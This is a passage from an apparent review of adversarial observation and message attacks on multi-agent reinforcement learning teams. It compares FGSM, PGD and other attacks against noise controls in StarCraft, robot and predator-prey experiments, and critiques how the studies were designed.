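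He, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this set-up with a learned attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, trained on recordings of earlier attacks, outputs each perturbation in a single pass, taking previous time steps into account. Over 10 random seeds, it reduced the team's reward more than Lin and colleagues' FGSM-based attack did. This is some evidence that planning across time steps helps. However, their method limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, while FGSM limits the change to each feature, so the size of the advantage depends on how they matched the two limits.

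### A smaller budget, and MAPPO

In 2022, Guo and colleagues tested QMIX and MAPPO on 2s3z and on a map with eleven Marines on each side. They used one step of untargeted FGSM with ε = 0.05. The last column gives the results of their separate test with a trained traitor.

| Map | Algorithm | Wins, clean | Wins under FGSM | Wins with one traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% |
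| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0% |
| 11 Marines | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 11 Marines | MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 0% |

In the paper's own results, MAPPO still won about two thirds of its games under attack on one map and almost a third on the other. This contradicts the paper's claim that the attack reduced the win rates of both algorithms to below 15%. MAPPO also earned a higher reward than QMIX on 2s3z, 17.91 compared with 11.85.

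In the traitor test, MAPPO's teams lost every game when one agent turned against them, so they depended on each agent at least as heavily as QMIX's teams did. Their advantage under FGSM must therefore come from how their networks respond to the perturbation, not from an ability to win with a faulty member.

Guo and colleagues note that the networks the agents use during play have the same structure in both algorithms. They suggest that the difference comes from training, where QMIX uses a mixing network and MAPPO a critic. Another possible reason is that a Q-network has to predict values, and the values of two actions can be nearly equal even when one is consistently better. MAPPO's training keeps raising the score of the better action, which may leave wider margins between the actions' scores. These experiments did not test this explanation, but comparing each network's margins with the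 size of its gradients would be a fairly easy way to do so.

The result could also reflect a weakness of the attack. One gradient step may find a good direction for QMIX's network and a poor one for MAPPO's, and Guo and colleagues didn't run an iterated attack to check. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The gap on 2s3z is too wide to be explained by chance in the 32 games, but it might be due to chance in how the two teams were trained.

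In the replays, the attacked agents seemed to fight normally but failed to cooperate, and lost. This fits an untargeted attack that mostly flips close decisions. It looks very different from the behavior of Lin and colleagues' Stalker, which left the battle.

### Twenty steps against one

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared FGSM with PGD under the same conditions, which neither of the previous two studies did. They attacked four QMIX teams and three teams trained with value decomposition networks (VDN), a simpler method that adds up the agents' Q-values instead of mixing them. Both kinds of team played on 2s3z, on a map with eight Marines a side, and on one with three Stalkers and five Zealots a side (3s5z). QMIX was also tested on a map with three Stalkers and six Zealots. In every attack, ε was 0.1 and the attacker perturbed one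 or two agents at each time step.

They ran 32 games per setting. Averaging the win rates over the seven teams gives:

| Attack | One victim | Two victims |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 93% | 91% |
| ATLA (a network trained to output perturbations) | 91% | 87% |
| PAAD (a network trained to choose target actions) | 66% | 17% |
| FGSM, one step | 62% | 14% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 59% | 17% |
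| RTCA, Zhou and Liu's own attack, one step | 47% | 8% |

The average win rate fell from 93% without an attack to 38% under either FGSM or PGD, although chance could hide a true difference between the two attacks of about five percentage points in either direction. PGD did slightly more harm than FGSM with one victim and slightly less with two. Over all 14 combinations of team and number of victims, the win rate was lower under FGSM in six, lower under PGD in five, and tied in three. The mean reward was 15.3 under FGSM and 15.5 under PGD.

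The 19 further gradient steps brought no noticeable gain. These networks may be close to linear within the budget, so that a single step already ends near the best corner. PGD may also have reached a higher loss without doing more harm, because once the victim has switched to another action, making it more certain of that action has no further effect. Or the search may have used a poor step size. Zhou and Liu report win rates and rewards but not the loss that each attack reached, which we would need to tell these explanations apart.

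Random noise, by contrast, was harmless. Zhou and Liu suggest that some noise helps the agents, because a few teams won more often with it, but many of these gains amount to a single game. The noise was uniform, and by the weighted-sum estimate, uniform noise at 0.1 on 96 features would do about as much harm as a gradient attack at 0.006, so it isn't surprising that the teams withstood it. Random sign noise at the same size would do about as much harm as a gradient attack at 0.01.

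Neither Lin and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues included a noise control. Lee and colleagues added normally distributed noise to one random agent's observation at each step but also forced random actions in the same test, so the results don't isolate the effect of the noise.

Although ATLA can plan ahead, it was barely more effective than noise. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the size of its task, because it has to choose a value for every feature of every agent's observation, and they trained it with all agents as victims. A learned attacker is therefore not a reliable measure of the worst case unless it harms the team at least as much as PGD does.

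### Choosing the victims

RTCA, the strongest attack in the comparison, takes only one gradient step. Its advantage comes from what it does before that step. At each time step, it searches for the victims and the wrong actions that would together lower the team's value the most:

$$\min_{M,\; a^M} \; Q\big(s, a^M, a^{-M}\big),$$

where $M$ is the set of victims, $a^M$ their new actions and $a^{-M}$ the clean actions of everyone else. The attacker then perturbs each chosen victim's observation with a loss that pulls towards the new action and away from the clean one.

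The other attacks in the comparison perturb randomly chosen agents, so some of their perturbations go to units that have little influence at that moment. On 3s5z, with one victim, RTCA cut the VDN team's win rate to 6%, compared with 42% for FGSM and 23% for PGD. RTCA had less of an advantage with the eight Marines, who all do the same job. There the QMIX team's win rate was 77% under PAAD and 84% under RTCA.

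The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing victims and how much from choosing actions. PAAD also chooses harmful actions, but for random victims, and on average it did no better than FGSM, which suggests that the choice of victims matters more. But PAAD relies on a different trained network, which may have picked less harmful actions. Running RTCA with random victims would separate the two effects.

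Zhou and Liu search with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines them at random and retains the better ones. They use 400 candidates. This seems unnecessary for a single victim, because 3s5z has eight agents with at most 14 actions each, so the attacker could score all 112 possibilities. Two victims give about 5,500 combinations, enough for a search to start saving time. In their test with one victim, the team won 39% of games when the population was 10 and 32% when it was 400, a difference of about two games.

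The attacker also needs a critic to score the candidates. Zhou and Liu train one by watching the team play with occasional random actions, so that the critic learns what happens after mistakes. They do this partly because, like Lin and colleagues, they expect the mixing network to evaluate bad actions poorly. With one victim, the new critic made little difference for QMIX. The team's average win rate under attack was 53% when the attacker used QMIX's own mixing network and 51% when it used the new critic. For VDN, the corresponding rates were 71% and 42%.

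Lee and colleagues report that victims of attacks that minimise QMIX's values often moved back and forth instead of doing something consistently harmful. They attribute this weakness to unreliable value estimates for poor actions. But Lin and colleagues' Stalker, directed by the same kind of values, walked away. How badly the estimates mislead an attacker probably varies by map and trained team.

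With four or more victims on 3s5z, the team lost every game under both RTCA and PAAD, so the attacks differed only in the reward the team earned. When all eight agents were victims, and an attacker could gain nothing by choosing among them, PAAD reduced the QMIX team's reward to 8.26 and RTCA reduced it to 9.13.

### Why the results differ

The QMIX results on 2s3z can now be set side by side:

| Study | Attack | Victims | ε | Wins |
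|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | FGSM, untargeted | One fixed Stalker | Varied | 28.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Iterated, towards lowest-rated action | One fixed Stalker | At least 0.21 | 7.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | FGSM, untargeted | Probably all five | 0.05 | 9.4% |
| Zhou and Liu | FGSM, untargeted | One at random per step | 0.1 | 65% |
| Zhou and Liu | PGD, untargeted | One at random per step | 0.1 | 65% |
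| Zhou and Liu | FGSM, untargeted | Two at random per step | 0.1 | 13% |
| Zhou and Liu | PGD, untargeted | Two at random per step | 0.1 | 13% |

The difference between Guo and colleagues' 9.4% and Lin and colleagues' 28.7% is the hardest to explain, since both figures come from one-step, untargeted attacks. The loss is an unlikely explanation. Guo and colleagues lower the clean action's Q-value and ignore the others, which should, if anything, weaken an attack on a Q-network whose gradients for different actions point the same way. The budget probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the 28.7% comes from a test over a range of budgets, and Lin and colleagues' iterated attack had at least four times the budget of Guo and colleagues' attack.

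Guo and colleagues never state how many agents they attacked. It was probably the whole team, because they write of perturbing the observations of agents in general and describe all the agents behaving oddly in the replays. In Zhou and Liu's experiments, attacking two agents instead of one cut the win rate from 65% to 13%, with nothing else changed, so a small attack on five agents could easily do more harm than a large attack on one.

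Attacking the same agent at every step also seems to make the attack more effective. If the victim is chosen at random at each step, each of the five agents receives a false observation about a fifth of the time and can often correct its mistake at the next step. Lin and colleagues' Stalker received a false observation at every step, so it had no such opportunity to recover. This may be why the team in their experiment won much less often than the one in Zhou and Liu's, though differences in budget could also explain this.

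The kind of unit matters too. The Marine team and the 3s5z team both have eight agents, but when FGSM attacked one random agent, QMIX won 90% of its games with the Marines and 65% on 3s5z. Presumably, Marines can cover for one another in a way that Stalkers and Zealots can't. An attack that looks weak on one map may therefore be strong on another, even if the networks are equally sensitive to it.

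More recent work hasn't replaced the one-step test. Lee and colleagues (2026) use FGSM with ε = 0.1 on one random agent per time step, which is close to Zhou and Liu's design with one victim. They improve on that design by training five teams per method, from different random seeds, on each of six maps. Using FGSM is defensible because PGD added little in Zhou and Liu's 2023 experiments, but those experiments used seven teams trained for two million steps. Lee and colleagues train theirs for 10 million, so it would be worth checking that a single gradient step is still enough.

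### Perturbed messages

Standen and colleagues tested their message attacks on a single victim in five small environments: a grid navigation game, two versions of a predator-prey game, and two versions of a road junction that cars must cross. The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL, a method for learning what to send.

An attacker who can alter only a few messages has to decide which messages to alter, which agent to target, and when to attack. Standen and colleagues compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to each message and sum the absolute values of its entries. They perturb the messages with the largest sums, choose as the victim the agent whose top messages have the largest total, and attack only when that total exceeds a threshold. This method needs one backward pass per agent and, unlike RTCA's critic, no training.

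The sum of the gradient's absolute values is the right score when a limit applies to each feature separately, because one FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times that sum. Standen and colleagues instead limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the achievable increase depends on the gradient's Euclidean length. Suppose one message has the gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1, 1). The sums are 3 and 4, so the method picks the second message. The lengths are 3 and 2, so perturbing the first would raise the loss 1.5 times as much. It is unknown how often this changes the ranking in practice, but using the length would require no extra computation.

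Their methods gave the best attack in half of the 30 scenarios. In those scenarios, they improved on the baselines by an average of 42%, so the typical gain over all 30 must be smaller. Choosing messages by gradient did at least as well as choosing them at random in almost every scenario. The attacks worked better at higher attack rates, in more complex environments, and on agents that shared full observations.

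In about four of the five environments, at least one of the two losses that favour harmful actions did better than the untargeted loss. The exception was one version of the predator game. This agrees with the StarCraft results, where the choice of target also mattered. The experiments don't separate one-step from iterated attacks, so they add nothing to the comparison between FGSM and PGD.

### Fixed maps and a scripted enemy

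A SMAC map starts every game with the same units in the same formation. A team can therefore learn a routine for that one battle, and even a few wrong actions may put it in a position it has rarely seen. *MARPO* (2025), which proposes a new training method, notes that SMAC's narrow range of opponents often leads agents to overfit. Some of the damage in these experiments may come from this overfitting, since agents trained on more varied positions might recover from the same wrong actions.

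Two newer benchmarks can be used to check this. SMACv2 changes the units and starting positions from game to game, and SMAC-Hard mixes several scripted opponents, switches their strategies at random and lets trained teams play each other. Lee and colleagues ran their attacks on SMACv2, where teams won less often even without an attack. Their own attack, which hides teammates from one another, did more damage than the conventional ones. But it also overrides some of the agents' actions, so the comparison with FGSM isn't purely between observation attacks.

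Because the enemy was scripted, the measured damage could be too low for a setting with capable opponents, even if it is too high for teams with broader training. When Lin and colleagues' Stalker hid, the enemy didn't track it down, and the game ended with the Stalker still alive.

The victims in the main experiments were also not trained against perturbations, although *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes four ways to do this. The StarCraft studies show that particular QMIX, VDN and MAPPO networks lost most of their games, in a simulated battle they had trained on many times, when an attacker with access to their weights perturbed the observations of two or more agents. Perturbing one agent was sometimes enough. Uniform noise of the same size had almost no effect on QMIX and VDN, so the losses depended on the direction of the perturbation.

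## Experiments on cooperative teams with continuous actions

When an agent outputs the strength and direction of a push, rather than choosing from a list of actions as in StarCraft, almost any perturbation changes its action slightly. Such small changes usually reduce the value only a little. MADDPG and similar methods train the actor to output the action with the highest critic value, and near that maximum the loss in value grows with the square of the distance from it. If a push that is off by 0.1 loses 0.04 in value, one that is off by 0.2 loses about 0.16.

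Gradient attacks have been less successful against these teams than in StarCraft, where uniform noise was nearly harmless. In one set of experiments on these teams, random noise did more harm than PGD.

### Noise against PGD in a predator-prey game

Guo, Liu and Zhou attacked teams of predators that chase prey around a plane. In the smaller game, three agents chase one prey, and each agent's observation has 16 numbers. In the larger game, six agents chase two prey, and each agent's observation has 30. Every action is two numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers trained one set of teams with MADDPG and another with FACMAC, which combines the agents' individual critics through a mixing network like QMIX's.

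Their attack, SAJA, first perturbs the victims' observations with PGD and then perturbs the resulting actions. They also ran the first half alone, as an ordinary observation attack with ε = 0.02 and 20 steps, and compared it with random sign noise of the same size. Each mean reward below comes from five runs of 500 episodes, and the last column is the standard error of the gap.

| Team | Victims | Clean | Sign noise | PGD | Gap | Error |
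|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, FACMAC | 1 | 194.66 | 186.11 | 189.35 | 3.24 | 2.6 |
| | 2 | | 183.43 | 185.41 | 1.98 | 2.6 |
| | 3 | | 180.58 | 189.20 | 8.62 | 2.6 |
| 3 agents, MADDPG | 1 | 134.59 | 130.63 | 133.50 | 2.87 | 2.0 |
| | 2 | | 131.14 | 132.87 | 1.73 | 1.9 |
| | 3 | | 129.09 | 131.78 | 2.69 | 2.0 |
| 6 agents, FACMAC | 1 | 311.55 | 307.74 | 309.75 | 2.01 | 3.0 |
| | 2 | | 304.94 | 307.61 | 2.67 | 2.9 |
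| | 3 | | 306.83 | 306.98 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| 6 agents, MADDPG | 1 | 33.67 | 33.01 | 33.72 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| | 2 | | 33.34 | 33.98 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| | 3 | | 33.02 | 33.78 | 0.76 | 0.9 |

Mean reward was lower under noise than under PGD in all 12 settings. Only one gap, the 8.62 for the FACMAC team with three victims, exceeds two standard errors, and it also exceeds three. Chance could explain any one of the other 11 gaps, but probably not all 11 being in the same direction. If the settings are independent, the 12 gaps combined amount to 3.8 standard errors, or 3.0 without the largest.

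These errors depend on whether the spreads in the paper are standard deviations, as it calls them in one place, or variances, as it calls them in another. They seem to be standard deviations. When the attacker added random noise to the actions of one defended team, the mean reward was 138.81 with one victim, 134.04 with two and 136.89 with three. If the spreads were variances, each mean would have an error of about 0.17, and attacking a third agent would really have helped the team. If they are standard deviations, the error is about 1.4, and chance can explain most of the differences between the means.

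PGD did little harm. Its largest effect was to lower the FACMAC team's reward by 4.8%, when two agents were attacked, while noise lowered the same team's reward by up to 7.2%. For the other three teams, no single PGD result is clearly below the reward without an attack. The six-agent MADDPG team had little reward to lose, since it earned about a ninth of what FACMAC earned in the same game.

### Why PGD did less harm than noise

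Sign noise is among the perturbations available to PGD, so the most harmful available perturbation does at least as much harm as noise. Since PGD did less harm than noise, it either optimized its objective poorly or used an objective that did not match the harm being measured.

Guo, Liu and Zhou plotted how far each attack moved the actions of the three-agent FACMAC team. The most common distance was smaller under PGD than under noise. PGD's loss gives this distance a weight of 0.99 and the critic's value a weight of 0.01, so PGD apparently did worse than noise on the main term of its loss.

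The distance term has zero gradient at the start of the search, but this does not fully explain the result, because the critic's term still moves the search from its starting point. If the search had never moved, the reward would have stayed at its clean level, but PGD lowered the FACMAC team's reward by 9.25 with two victims, about 3.5 standard errors.

The two loss terms have different units, so their weights are less unequal in effect than they look. The FACMAC team earns about 195 points per episode, and episodes seem to last 25 steps. If the critic predicts unscaled reward, the discount factor of 0.85 gives Q-values of around 50. Lowering the critic's value by 1 would then raise the loss about as much as moving the actions by another 0.01, so the critic could keep influencing the search well after the first step.

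The step size, which neither the paper nor its appendix gives, is another possible cause. With 20 steps, any step size below 0.001 would leave every feature short of the 0.02 limit, while sign noise always puts every feature at the limit. A step size that small would explain why PGD moved the actions less and did less harm.

The last candidate is the misleading part of the critic's gradient, which arises because the critic receives the perturbed state. In a well-trained team, the useful part, which reflects the changed action, may nearly vanish at the clean observation. If the clean action is at the peak of the critic's value, a small change in the action barely changes the value. If the action is at the end of its range, the actor's output function is almost flat, so a small change in the observation barely changes the action. In both cases, the misleading part can determine the direction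 in which PGD changes nearly every feature. PGD then moves towards an observation that the critic values less, regardless of how it affects the agents' actions.

Running the second half of SAJA alone helps narrow this down. This half leaves the observations clean and uses PGD to change each number in the victims' actions by up to 0.05. It has the same critic, weights and number of steps, and it also starts where the distance term is flat. Yet in 11 of the 12 settings, it lowered the mean reward more than random sign noise on the actions did. With all three FACMAC agents as victims, PGD lowered the mean reward by 15.3 points and noise lowered it by 3.7, a difference of more than four standard errors.

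In this attack the critic receives the true state, so its gradient contains only the effect of the action. Because the attack succeeds, neither the flat start nor the weights are enough to make an attack fail, and the critic was accurate enough to be useful. The likely causes of the observation attack's failure are therefore the perturbed state and the step size, which the algorithm sets separately for observations. Rerunning that attack with the critic at the true state, and recording the loss it reaches, would probably distinguish between them.

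The same comparison is evidence against using action distance as a measure of harm. Guo, Liu and Zhou point out that, among the four attacks that perturb observations, those that moved the actions further also lowered the reward more. They take this as confirmation that maximising the distance works. But random sign noise on the actions changes every action component by the full 0.05, the most PGD is allowed. PGD did about four times as much harm without moving the actions any further, so the direction of the change must matter as well.

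### Combining the two halves

The full SAJA attack lowered the reward more than either half alone in 10 of the 12 settings. The largest drop was 9.9%. Sign noise beat the PGD search on observations, so sign noise on the observations followed by PGD on the actions might well do more harm than SAJA. The paper doesn't test this combination.

Guo, Liu and Zhou also compared a loss based almost entirely on the critic's value, one based almost entirely on action distance, and a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the lowest reward in 12 of 15 settings, though by less than 0.2 points in three of them. These tests used the full attack, so they don't show which term weakened the search on observations. Even the action-distance loss included the critic's value with a weight of one in a million, which is enough to determine the first step.

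Another test attacked all three FACMAC agents and varied the budget for observations and actions up to a total of 0.10. PGD on observations alone did at least as much harm as every version of SAJA with a smaller total budget. PGD on observations therefore becomes more harmful as ε grows. The test had no noise control, so it is unclear whether PGD overtakes noise at those budgets.

### Predators trained to resist attacks

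The same experiments included five teams trained to withstand perturbations. Four had trained against PAAD or ATLA, the learned attackers from the StarCraft comparison. The fifth used M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for harmful actions by its teammates.

Noise left a lower mean reward than PGD in 10 of these 15 settings, and in three of them the gap exceeded two standard errors. The largest of these three gaps was 8.25, for the six-agent team trained against PAAD, with one victim. In the five settings where PGD left the lower mean, the gap was always less than one standard error. One of the entries may be a copying error, because PGD's mean and spread for the M3DDPG team are identical with one victim and with two.

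Guo, Liu and Zhou suggest that robust training can make a team more vulnerable to SAJA by giving the attacker cleaner gradients. The full attack took a larger share of the reward from the three defended MADDPG teams (3.9% to 7.0%) than from the undefended one (2.6% to 5.4%). However, in most cases the difference is only a few points of reward, with a standard error of nearly 3, and all nine comparisons reuse the results of a single undefended team. For PGD on observations alone, there is no clear difference between the defended and undefended teams. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require more trained teams.

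### Robot hands with a safety limit

Zhu and colleagues provide a second comparison between noise and gradients, on teams that must keep a safety cost low while they earn reward. In their main task, six agents control parts of two simulated robot hands that turn two objects around each other. The team incurs a cost of 1 at every step at which one particular finger moves beyond a set range. With ε = 0.06, they compared uniform noise, MAD and an attack called Max-Cost, which uses PGD to maximise the cost that a critic predicts. These are the mean results with three victims:

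| Training algorithm | Reward, clean | Noise | MAD | Cost, clean | Noise | MAD | Max-Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 497.4 | 507.3 | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 597.4 | 614.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 609.7 | 626.0 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 501.9 | 531.6 | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 |

Noise lowered the reward more than MAD for all four algorithms. With one or two victims, noise did so in only three of eight settings. The rewards also have wide spreads, from 33 to 59, and the paper doesn't give the number of episodes behind each mean. If the spreads are across five runs, the largest of the four gaps between noise and MAD, 29.7, is only 1.1 standard errors. If they are across several hundred episodes, all four gaps are probably real. The safest reading is that MAD had no consistent advantage over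 noise, even though uniform noise is a weaker control than sign noise.

The experiments may not have tested MAD fairly. The printed algorithm has no random start, so on a deterministic policy it would return the observation unchanged. MAD did affect most of these teams, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm, or randomly sampled actions may have moved the search in an arbitrary direction away from its starting point, where the gradient is zero.

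Max-Cost, the critic-guided attack, targets the safety cost and raised it more than noise did in nine of the 12 combinations of algorithm and number of victims. The difference was clearest for MAPPO-Lag, where Max-Cost caused safety costs of 5.4, 9.4 and 18.6 with one, two and three victims, while noise and MAD caused none. A violation in this task requires one finger to move too far, which undirected changes to the agents' actions may not cause.

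Max-Cost also starts at the clean observation, but its loss isn't flat there, so it avoids MAD's flat start. It also gives the critic the true state, which avoids the misleading gradient in SAJA. This fits the explanation of what went wrong in the predator-prey game, but the tasks and budgets differ too much to prove it.

Noise beat Max-Cost in three settings, including MACPO with three victims, where noise led to a cost of 128.8 and Max-Cost to 122.6. This team already broke the limit often without an attack, so almost any disturbance may have raised its cost.

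### What joint planning and larger budgets added

Zhu and colleagues' joint two-stage attack raised the mean cost above Max-Cost's in all 12 settings, by 1.3 to 9.6. The 95% confidence interval for the gain includes zero in four of them. The intervals and p-values are consistent with only five pairs of runs per setting.

One repeated measurement suggests how uncertain these costs are. With two victims on the WCMASAC team, a version of the attack guided by the reward critic gave a cost of 21.5 in the main results and 15.1 in a later test that appears to use the same settings. This 6.4 difference is larger than most of the gains the paper reports over simpler critic-guided attacks.

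In another task, six agents drive the joints of a running robot, which incurs a safety cost whenever it comes too close to a moving obstacle. At ε = 0.08, the attack that used the reward critic to maximise predicted reward caused the highest safety cost for all four algorithms. A critic trained to predict safety cost is therefore not always the best guide for causing harm, at least when the attacker looks only one step ahead. As an explanation, Zhu and colleagues suggest that high-reward actions may lie close to the safety boundary in some environments. Noise and MAD often reduced the reward sharply in this task when they perturbed more agents' observations.

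A larger ε did not always do more harm, and the number of victims had a clearer effect. On the robot hands, attacks on one WCMASAC agent were most effective when ε was between 0.04 and 0.06. For the running robot trained with MACPO, both reward and cost mostly fluctuated once ε exceeded 0.04. One possible reason is that a larger ε lets the search reach actions that were rare in the critic's training, where the predictions that guide the attack may be wrong.

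With three victims on the robot hands, both Max-Cost and the two-stage attack took more than half a second per step. Noise requires almost no computation, so a gradient attack that is no more effective isn't worth running.

### Planning with a learned model

An older attack replaces the critic with a model of the environment. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, introduced c-MBA, which trains a network $f$ to predict the next state from the current state and the team's actions. The attacker chooses a failure state $s_{\text{fail}}$, such as one in which the robot has stopped moving, and uses PGD to minimise

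$$d\big(f(s, \pi(\tilde{o})),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance. The model receives the true state $s$, and the perturbation enters only through the actions, so the gradient has no misleading part. The search starts from random sign noise at the full budget.

The attacker can set the failure state by hand or take it from recorded play, using the state that followed the lowest reward. Recorded failure states worked as well as or better than hand-set ones in the single-victim tests that limited the change to each feature, so an attacker doesn't need to know what the features mean. However, c-MBA plans only one step ahead, so it can miss attacks that take several steps to cause a failure.

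Pham and colleagues tested the attack on MADDPG teams in multi-agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots whose joints or legs belong to different agents. They compared it with uniform noise, normally distributed noise and a gradient baseline adapted from Lin and colleagues' StarCraft attack, which takes several gradient-sign steps towards actions chosen by a learned harmful policy. They did not test untargeted PGD or MAD.

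One experiment used a four-legged robot with one agent per leg, one victim agent and ε = 0.05. c-MBA reduced the reward about 1.7 times as much as the gradient baseline, 6 times as much as Gaussian noise and 9 times as much as uniform noise. The gradient baseline therefore reduced the reward roughly 3.6 times as much as Gaussian noise. In one recorded episode, c-MBA made the robot flip over after 440 steps, while the robot stayed upright under the other attacks.

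The gradient baseline did much worse on a running robot with six agents, where the budget limited the sum of all the changes to 1.0 rather than the change to each feature. c-MBA reduced the reward by up to 2.6 times as much as the gradient baseline, but only up to 1.4 times as much as either kind of noise. If these maxima come from the same setting, the baseline reduced the reward only about half as much as noise did. This may be because the baseline's optimiser uses sign steps, which spread the change equally over all features, whereas a limit on the sum favours concentrating it on the few features that matter most.

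The baseline also failed in a particle game like the predator-prey one, because its harmful policy never learned to lower the team's reward. In that game, c-MBA was only slightly better than noise with two victims but much better with three.

The attack worked even with an inaccurate model of the environment. Pham and colleagues attacked the same leg of the four-legged robot using models with mean squared errors of 0.33, 0.69 and 0.79, compared with 1.24 for an untrained network, and all three attacks did comparable damage. A gradient attacker mainly needs to know which changes worsen the team's performance, and a model can identify these even if it predicts the size of their effects poorly.

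Choosing which agents to attack was harder. At each step, Pham and colleagues tried every set of victims and kept the one whose predicted next state was closest to failure. In most cases this did less harm than attacking the best fixed set throughout, which agrees with the StarCraft experiments, where attacking the same agent at every step also seemed to help. Training a network to choose the victims worked better. On the running robot with six agents, at ε = 0.05, the loss of reward was 33% larger than with fixed victims and 80% larger than with random ones.

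### When the gradient helps

The number of features explains only part of these results. By the weighted-sum estimate, a gradient attack on the predators could have at most 4 times the effect of sign noise with 16 features and 5.5 times with 30, compared with nearly 10 times for a StarCraft agent with 96. A poor search can more easily lose a fourfold advantage than a tenfold one. But a short observation can't make a gradient attack do worse than noise. The attack on the FACMAC team's actions had only six numbers to change, for an estimated advantage of 2.4, and it still did about four times as much harm as noise. The harm can exceed the estimate because the estimate compares single changes. Over an episode, noise tends to cancel out, pushing a predator left at one step and right at the next, while an attack can keep pushing it the same way.

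The gain from using a gradient seems to depend more on whether the harm lies in a particular direction. An attacker has to find the right direction to push one robot finger past its limit, and random noise rarely does. If a predator's value falls equally fast whichever way its push changes, only the size of the change matters, and noise can work almost as well as a gradient. MAD is best suited to this second case, where it also improves least on noise.

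An accurate critic doesn't help if the attacker evaluates it at the wrong state. A rough model of the environment worked well when the attacker used it correctly. Even with a good loss, an attack can fail because its step is too small or is of a type that doesn't suit the budget. An attacker can guard against most of these failures by starting from several random sign patterns, scoring every candidate with the critic at the true state, and keeping the one that harms the team most. By the critic's estimate, the result is never less harmful than the noise patterns it started from. That attack would be a fairer test of PGD than the versions that did less harm than noise in the predator-prey and robot-hand experiments.

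## Experiments in competitive games

A trained opponent may exploit a mistake more effectively than StarCraft's scripted enemies do, and an opponent that is still training can learn which mistakes to expect. But very few researchers have tested gradient attacks on observations in games against trained opponents. The best PGD results come from one study of two simulated games, and much of the other evidence comes from attacks that don't falsify the victim's observations.

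### Mistakes that only a learning opponent exploits

Consider a penalty shoot-out, with invented numbers. A goalkeeper dives left or right with equal probability and saves every shot that goes the way it dives. The striker also shoots each way half the time. The table compares two attacks on the keeper's observations:

| Attack | Dives to the left | Saves against a fixed striker | Saves against a learning striker |
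|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses every dive | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Turns 60% of right dives into left dives | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The fixed striker keeps shooting each way half the time, so both dives are equally good and no attack can lower the keeper's payoff against this striker. The learning striker discovers the keeper's bias in the last row and always shoots right. Reversing every dive changes all the keeper's actions but leaves the keeper as unpredictable as before, so even the learning striker gains nothing.

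An attack can therefore appear harmless against a fixed opponent but harm the policy against one that learns, if the errors form a pattern. An untargeted attack may produce such a pattern because some actions are easier to flip than others. A critic estimates this damage poorly because it learned its values against particular opponents, so it rates a mistake as harmless if none of them punished it.

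A learning opponent can also beat an agent that is not under attack. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a new player trained against each of four fixed agents in competitive Pokémon battles and won about 100% of its games against all four after 3 million training steps. An observation attack could hardly lower those agents' win rates any further, though it might let the opponent reach 100% sooner.

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against defended versions of the Go program KataGo, and its methods changed as it learned. After about 220 million steps, it gave up most of the board to set up one large capture. By about 270 million, it mostly used a different trap. In every game their expert analysed, it won through a key capture that the victim had misjudged. An opponent might learn to exploit the errors of a victim with perturbed observations in the same way, but the PGD tests below used opponents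 that did not learn during the games.

### Two trained armies

A year before their StarCraft comparison of FGSM and PGD, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, attacked one side in Battle, a simulated fight between two armies of 64 agents. The victims had trained with mean-field actor-critic (MFAC), a method for large teams in which each agent treats its neighbours as one average neighbour. The opponents had trained with a different actor-critic method, and their observations stayed clean. The attack was untargeted PGD with 10 steps, a cross-entropy loss and ε = 0.075. Each row gives the results of 50 games:

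| Victims | Games won | Enemies killed | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 61.8 | 294 |
| 8 | 48% | 59.2 | 280 |
| 16 | 24% | 53.7 | 250 |
| 32 | 0% | 42.3 | 185 |
| 48 | 0% | 35.6 | 152 |
| 64 | 0% | 26.4 | 102 |

With eight victims, the fall from 33 wins to 24 is only about 1.8 standard errors, although the number of kills also fell. With 16 victims, the damage is clear. The army won nearly two thirds fewer games but killed only 13% fewer enemies, presumably because the two sides were closely matched and a small loss of strength changed the outcome of many games. The steep fall in wins is therefore weak evidence that the opponents were exploiting particular mistakes.

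Attacked agents struck at empty squares and stopped advancing together. Agents with clean observations may have caused some of the harm. An MFAC agent's network also takes in the average of its neighbours' last actions, so a victim's wrong action affects what its neighbours do next. Zhou and Liu mention that perturbing some agents can influence others but did not measure this effect.

They ran the same attack in Pursuit, where 32 predators chase 64 trained prey. The predators' reward fell from 3,674 to 3,012 with eight victims, 2,356 with 16 and 1,089 with all 32. Each victim thus lowered the team's reward by about 80 points, compared with the average of 115 that each predator earned without an attack. This loss per victim hardly changed with the number of victims, so the other predators probably carried on much as before and the prey gained little extra from the confusion. The paper also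 lists rewards of 979 and 1,000 for 48 and 64 attacked agents, although Pursuit has only 32 predators. Both are close to the reward for 32 victims, so they may come from repeat runs with every predator attacked.

Neither game had a random-noise control, which is a serious gap because Guo, Liu and Zhou found that noise harmed smaller teams of predators more than PGD did. The paper also appears to test only one trained MFAC team per game. Its results show that an army under PGD loses to a competent opponent, but not how much of the loss came from following the gradient or how much less a scripted opponent would have gained.

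### Noise and a trained attacker in two small games

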